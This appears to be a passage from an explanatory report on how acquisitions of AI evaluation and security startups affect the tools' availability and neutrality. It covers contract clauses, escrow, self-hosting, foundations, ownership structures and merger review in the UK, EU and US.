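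The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the lab or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the lab's control, with contractual protections and suitable conflict-of-interest policies. Promptfoo's team meets none of these conditions for OpenAI's models.

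The definition is less strict than it sounds when an evaluator tests a competitor's models, because it only covers dependence on the lab being tested, and a team employed by OpenAI doesn't depend on Google. The conflict-of-interest policies would have to cover an owner that would profit from a bad result. The clearest part of the Illinois rule also concerns an assessor with a stake in the lab being tested, but another worry about Promptfoo is that it might be unfair to OpenAI's competitors.

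"Operational dependence" could cause more trouble for cybersecurity companies. If a company's main security agent runs only on one lab's model, that lab could disable the product by cutting off access, so it would be hard to call the company operationally independent when it evaluates that lab. A company that can switch between several models has a stronger claim to independence. CrowdStrike's independence would face a similar question if it evaluated Nemotron, the basis of SafeMind.

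A qualified evaluator also needs expertise in the risk it is testing for, good information security and a willingness to protect confidential information. Cisco's published tests show that it has experience jailbreaking models, but that alone wouldn't qualify a team to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The code exempts a lab from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been assessed. The second is when the lab searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. Acquisitions make the second exemption more likely to apply. When a lab buys an evaluation team, the team can no longer evaluate that lab's models independently, and other labs may not want to hire people who now work for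 a competitor. A sale to a security company usually leaves the team available to more labs.

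## What can keep a tool available and neutral after a sale?

Contracts and self-hosted copies can keep a tool available for months or years after a sale, but they do much less to keep it neutral. A competition authority could in principle require a new owner to treat every maker's models alike, but authorities review few purchases of very small startups. The British authority reviewed the best-known acqui-hire and cleared it.

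### Contract terms

A customer has the best chance of getting protective terms before it signs or renews, while the vendor still wants its business.

A change-of-control clause usually lets the customer end the contract within a set period after the vendor changes hands. A good clause also refunds fees for the unused months, but it doesn't keep the tool running. If the contract defines a change of control as the transfer of more than half the voting shares, an acqui-hire may not trigger the clause, because it may transfer no shares. A customer can ask for a wider definition that includes the sale of the product's code or the departure of most of its engineers. Vendors dislike these clauses because a buyer will pay less for contracts that customers can end after the sale. The buyers' accounts for Apex and Pangea suggest that existing revenue mattered little to the price, so agreeing to a clause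 may lower a small startup's sale price less than it expects.

A minimum-notice clause requires the vendor to keep the service running for a fixed time after announcing a shutdown. Humanloop gave 53 days' notice, but a bank that needs six months to approve a new supplier would want at least 180. If the vendor's staff have left and its money has gone to creditors, a customer could win a lawsuit and still recover little. The customer usually can't sue the lab that hired the staff, because the lab never signed the contract. Paying quarterly instead of yearly reduces how much the customer can lose.

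An export clause lets the customer take its prompts, test cases, scores and logs in a documented format. The clause helps after any kind of sale, as long as the customer exports them before the service closes. It fails if the export leaves out something the tests need, such as the grading rules, and many customers will discover the gap only when they try to move. A customer can find gaps earlier by loading an export into a different tool once a year and running a few tests.

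### Escrow and self-hosting

In source-code escrow, a third party holds a copy of the vendor's code and releases it to the customer after an event listed in the contract, such as bankruptcy or the end of support. The customer applies to the escrow company, the vendor gets some time to object, and the customer then receives the code with permission to use it for its own purposes.

Escrow was designed for software that a customer could install and run for years. A hosted testing tool also needs cloud settings, a library of attacks and sometimes a trained model that grades the replies. If the vendor deposited only the code, the customer can't use it for testing. The deposit may also be a year old. Even a complete and recent copy needs engineers to run it, which a small customer may not have. Escrow doesn't help if the tool becomes biased or more expensive after the sale, because the service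 is still running.

Running the tool on the customer's own servers is simpler. The vendor can't switch off the customer's copy unless it needs a licence key or has to contact the vendor, as Agent Scan does. But the copy, like LLM Guard, becomes outdated once updates stop.

An old copy can also help the customer check for bias. Suppose a customer runs the version from before the sale alongside the new one. Claude and GPT each fail 6% of the attacks in the old version, but in the new version Claude fails 12% and GPT still fails 6%. The new owner may have biased the test, or a newly discovered attack may work better on Claude. The customer can look at the attacks added since the sale and judge whether they matter for its own application.

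### Giving the project to a foundation

A startup can transfer an open-source project to a neutral foundation, such as the Linux Foundation. The foundation typically takes over the name and the official repository, and sets rules for who can approve changes. A company that later buys the startup can't unilaterally close the project or put the next official version under a stricter licence. Anthropic did this in December 2025 with the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

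If Protect AI had given LLM Guard and its name to a foundation before the company was sold, Palo Alto Networks could still have stopped paying people to work on it. But other contributors could have continued under the original name, and users wouldn't have had to find and vet a stranger's fork. A foundation seldom pays for daily engineering, though, so a project can still stall if one company employed nearly all of its developers. The startup also usually keeps the hosted service and private attack data. Investors may object to giving away a well-known name that would raise the startup's price.

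### Owners who are harder to buy out

A nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates frontier models, has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it by buying shares. A nonprofit's board can still sell its assets, although the proceeds must normally go to the organisation's purpose. The board can also create a business that takes outside investment. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation.

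Public benefit corporations, the form Apollo Research adopted, are easier to sell because they have shareholders, who can vote to accept an offer. In Delaware, where many American startups are incorporated, the directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. The board therefore has a legal basis for choosing a lower bid from a buyer who promises to keep a testing tool neutral. Customers can't force the board to choose that bid, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh these interests. After the sale, the new owner can vote to drop the stated purpose.

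A startup could go further and give an outside foundation a special share with a veto over any sale. Venture investors would rarely agree to this, because their funds eventually need to sell their stakes.

None of these forms stops employees from resigning. A lab that wants a nonprofit's researchers can offer them jobs, and California courts generally won't enforce contracts that forbid people from working for a competitor. The nonprofit would keep its name, money and code but might lose the people who could update its tests.

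### One customer, three sales

An insurer might use a hosted tool to compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under a two-year contract that starts on 1 January 2027, paying $60,000 each January. The contract lets the insurer leave with a refund if most of the vendor's shares change hands. It also requires the vendor to give 180 days' notice before closing the service, provide a full export of the insurer's data, and keep its source code in escrow. The vendor's basic program is open source and belongs to a foundation, and the insurer runs a copy on its own server with its own API keys.

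Each sale takes effect on 1 September 2027, when four months of prepaid service, worth $20,000, remain. In the acqui-hire, the service shuts down that day after only 60 days' notice. In the other two cases, the buyer takes over the whole company and keeps the tool running.

| Protection | A lab hires the team | A lab buys the company | A cybersecurity incumbent buys the company |
|---|---|---|---|
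| **Change of control** | Nothing, because no shares changed hands | Can leave with $20,000 | Can leave with $20,000 |
| **180 days' notice** | A claim against a company that may have little money | Service until at least 28 February 2028, even if the lab announces a closure at once | The same, but a move to a new product may not count as a closure |
| **Export** | Tests and scores, if downloaded by 1 September | Tests and scores at any time | Tests and scores at any time |
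| **Escrow** | The code, with nobody from the vendor to help run it | Nothing while the service runs | Nothing while the service runs |
| **Own server** | Tests continue with ageing attacks | Tests continue, and the old version helps to check for bias | Tests continue without the buyer's platform |
| **Foundation** | Outsiders can keep updating the open program | The lab can't close the open program alone | The incumbent can't close the open program alone |

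In the acqui-hire, the insurer can rely only on its own copy and its latest export. It is also owed a refund for the four prepaid months, but must collect it from the company the team left behind.

After the lab's purchase, the insurer's main concern is whether the comparison is still fair. It could have asked for a right to end its contract if the tool stopped supporting any of the three makers' models. The new owner can't promise more than that, because a competing lab may refuse to supply its models. Tests on the insurer's own server would probably continue, since the insurer pays each lab directly.

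The incumbent's purchase may cause the insurer no trouble for 16 months, while the contract fixes the price and terms. The insurer will have a problem at the end of 2028 if the incumbent renews the tool only as part of its platform. An option to renew the standalone tool for another year at a capped price would have given the insurer more time to compare alternatives.

### How merger review works

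In a merger review, a government authority examines whether a deal would harm competition. It can clear the deal, try to block it, or allow it with conditions. If an AI lab buys a testing tool, one condition could be that the lab keeps supporting competitors' models on equal terms.

In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits purchases of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. Antitrust agencies review most deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). The FTC explains that the agencies typically have 30 days for a first assessment after companies file the notice required by the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act.

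Tenable's purchase of Apex fell below that threshold, as did both published valuations of Promptfoo, though OpenAI may have paid more. Most disclosed prices for AI security startups are above it, but small deals are the least likely to have a public price. An acqui-hire may avoid the filing at any price, as Inflection's did, because only purchases of voting shares or assets require one, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*.

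European thresholds are harder for a startup to reach because they mostly depend on sales. The EU's main tests require at least two of the companies involved to each have more than €100 million in EU sales. Even Zenity, priced at $700 million, is expected to bring F5 only about $20 million in revenue in its first months.

### A team can count as a business

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry into Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). It first had to decide whether the deal was a merger, because Inflection still existed as a company.

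Under UK law, the test for a merger is whether two "enterprises" have stopped being distinct. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* defines an enterprise as a set of business activities, which need not be a separate legal entity. A group of employees can qualify if their know-how lets a particular activity continue. Because Microsoft also licensed Inflection's technology, the team it hired from Inflection could continue its earlier plans for consumer products at Microsoft. The CMA concluded that this was a merger, and that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough "even without further assets".

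The CMA also needed to find a sufficient link to the UK market. Microsoft and Inflection together had to supply at least 25% of some product, and the deal had to increase that share. The CMA measured share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share because Microsoft's investment gave it influence over OpenAI. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, added less than five percentage points, but any increase was enough.

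The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi was a weak competitor. It had few British users and had struggled to keep them. Other companies could easily copy its features if customers came to want them. Inflection's service for businesses had barely started.

A similar review might not have helped Humanloop's customers. An evaluation platform and a lab may not sell the same product, in which case the deal would not meet the share test. If the CMA had been able to review the deal, it would probably have noticed the many competing platforms. A customer can lose a tool it depends on without any real loss of competition.

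### What other authorities have said

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, also concluded that the Inflection deal was a merger. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) explains that the price passed Germany's €400 million threshold, but Pi had too few German users for the authority to review the deal.

The European Commission called Microsoft's deal with Inflection a "concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger, but took no decision on it. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reports that all seven countries that had asked the Commission to review the deal withdrew their requests. A ruling by the EU's highest court on 3 September 2024 had made those requests invalid. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, explains that a country can refer a deal below the EU's merger thresholds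 only if it could have reviewed the deal itself, which ACM could not.

Some countries have "call-in" powers, which let them examine smaller deals. At least eight EU members had them by August 2025, including Italy, Ireland and Denmark. That month, the Commission's outgoing antitrust chief said acqui-hires might soon face the scrutiny they had avoided, according to Reuters' *Big Tech's acquihire deals face regulatory scrutiny, outgoing EU antitrust official says* (2025). The Commission has since encouraged members to refer such deals to it.

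Italy, for example, had already referred Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai to the European Commission, which cleared it without conditions. Run:ai is an Israeli startup whose software schedules work on AI chips. Crowell's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* cites the case as evidence that referrals survived the court ruling. But Nvidia challenged the referral in court, and its challenge was still pending in June 2026. In *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*, Boyce (2026) reports that an Irish official fears a win for Nvidia would leave several national authorities reviewing the same deal separately.

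The European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 could make review of these sales either stricter or more lenient. According to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*, they would extend scrutiny to labour markets, which matters when a buyer mainly wants the staff. They would also create an "innovation shield" that helps startups' deals get favourable treatment.

American officials have mostly issued warnings. In January 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said the agency could examine a talent deal even if nobody had filed a notice (Bloomberg, *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws*, 2026). A day later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in a television interview that the agency was beginning to check whether companies were using acqui-hires to avoid merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026).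 That spring, the agency also asked about acqui-hires in a public inquiry into its filing rules.

Ferguson told MLex (2026) that by June the FTC had become better at finding these deals before they closed, which matters because deals are hard to undo afterwards. He remained doubtful about "killer acquisitions", in which a dominant company buys a smaller one to eliminate it as a competitor. He argued that competition among language models was so intense that companies were more likely to buy technology to improve their own products. The labs' purchases of developer tools fit his description, but customers lost the tools anyway. SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, found that five of the 25 companies Big Tech bought in 2025 had partly or entirely ended their services.

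The warnings haven't led to many challenges. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the American agencies cleared or declined to challenge a series of large technology, AI and cybersecurity deals.

### HiddenLayer has stayed independent so far

A startup can also raise more money instead of selling itself. HiddenLayer, an Austin company founded in 2022, sells model-file scanning, simulated attacks and protection for AI agents while they run. On 2 September 2026, it announced a $100 million funding round led by the investment firm Delta-v Capital. That brought its total funding to over $155 million, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*.

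HiddenLayer (2026) claims that its yearly subscription revenue grew more than tenfold in the past year and that it signed more than 50 new customers, but it doesn't give the starting revenue. Still, the funding round shows that a security startup can attract a large investment without belonging to a platform, even after incumbents have bought many of its competitors.

HiddenLayer has some ties to the businesses whose models it protects. Microsoft's venture fund joined its funding round, and HiddenLayer says it helps a leading frontier-model company protect more than 700 million weekly users. Neither relationship gives a lab control of the company, but a customer who wants a neutral tool has reason to ask about both.

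The new money also gives the founders less reason to accept a cheap sale than they would have at a small startup, if all $155 million carries an ordinary liquidation preference. HiddenLayer would cost about $870 million at the multiple Apex achieved, 5.6 times the capital raised. That is more than F5 agreed to pay for Zenity, and fewer companies could afford it. But the investors still need an exit, and HiddenLayer didn't promise to stay independent when it announced the round.

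A well-funded company can be sold soon after it raises money. Zenity (2026) announced on 3 August that it had raised $125 million to speed up its global expansion, and four months later it agreed to be bought by F5. If the sale closes when F5 expects, a customer who signed a two-year contract in August because Zenity looked securely funded will have a new vendor within about eight months.
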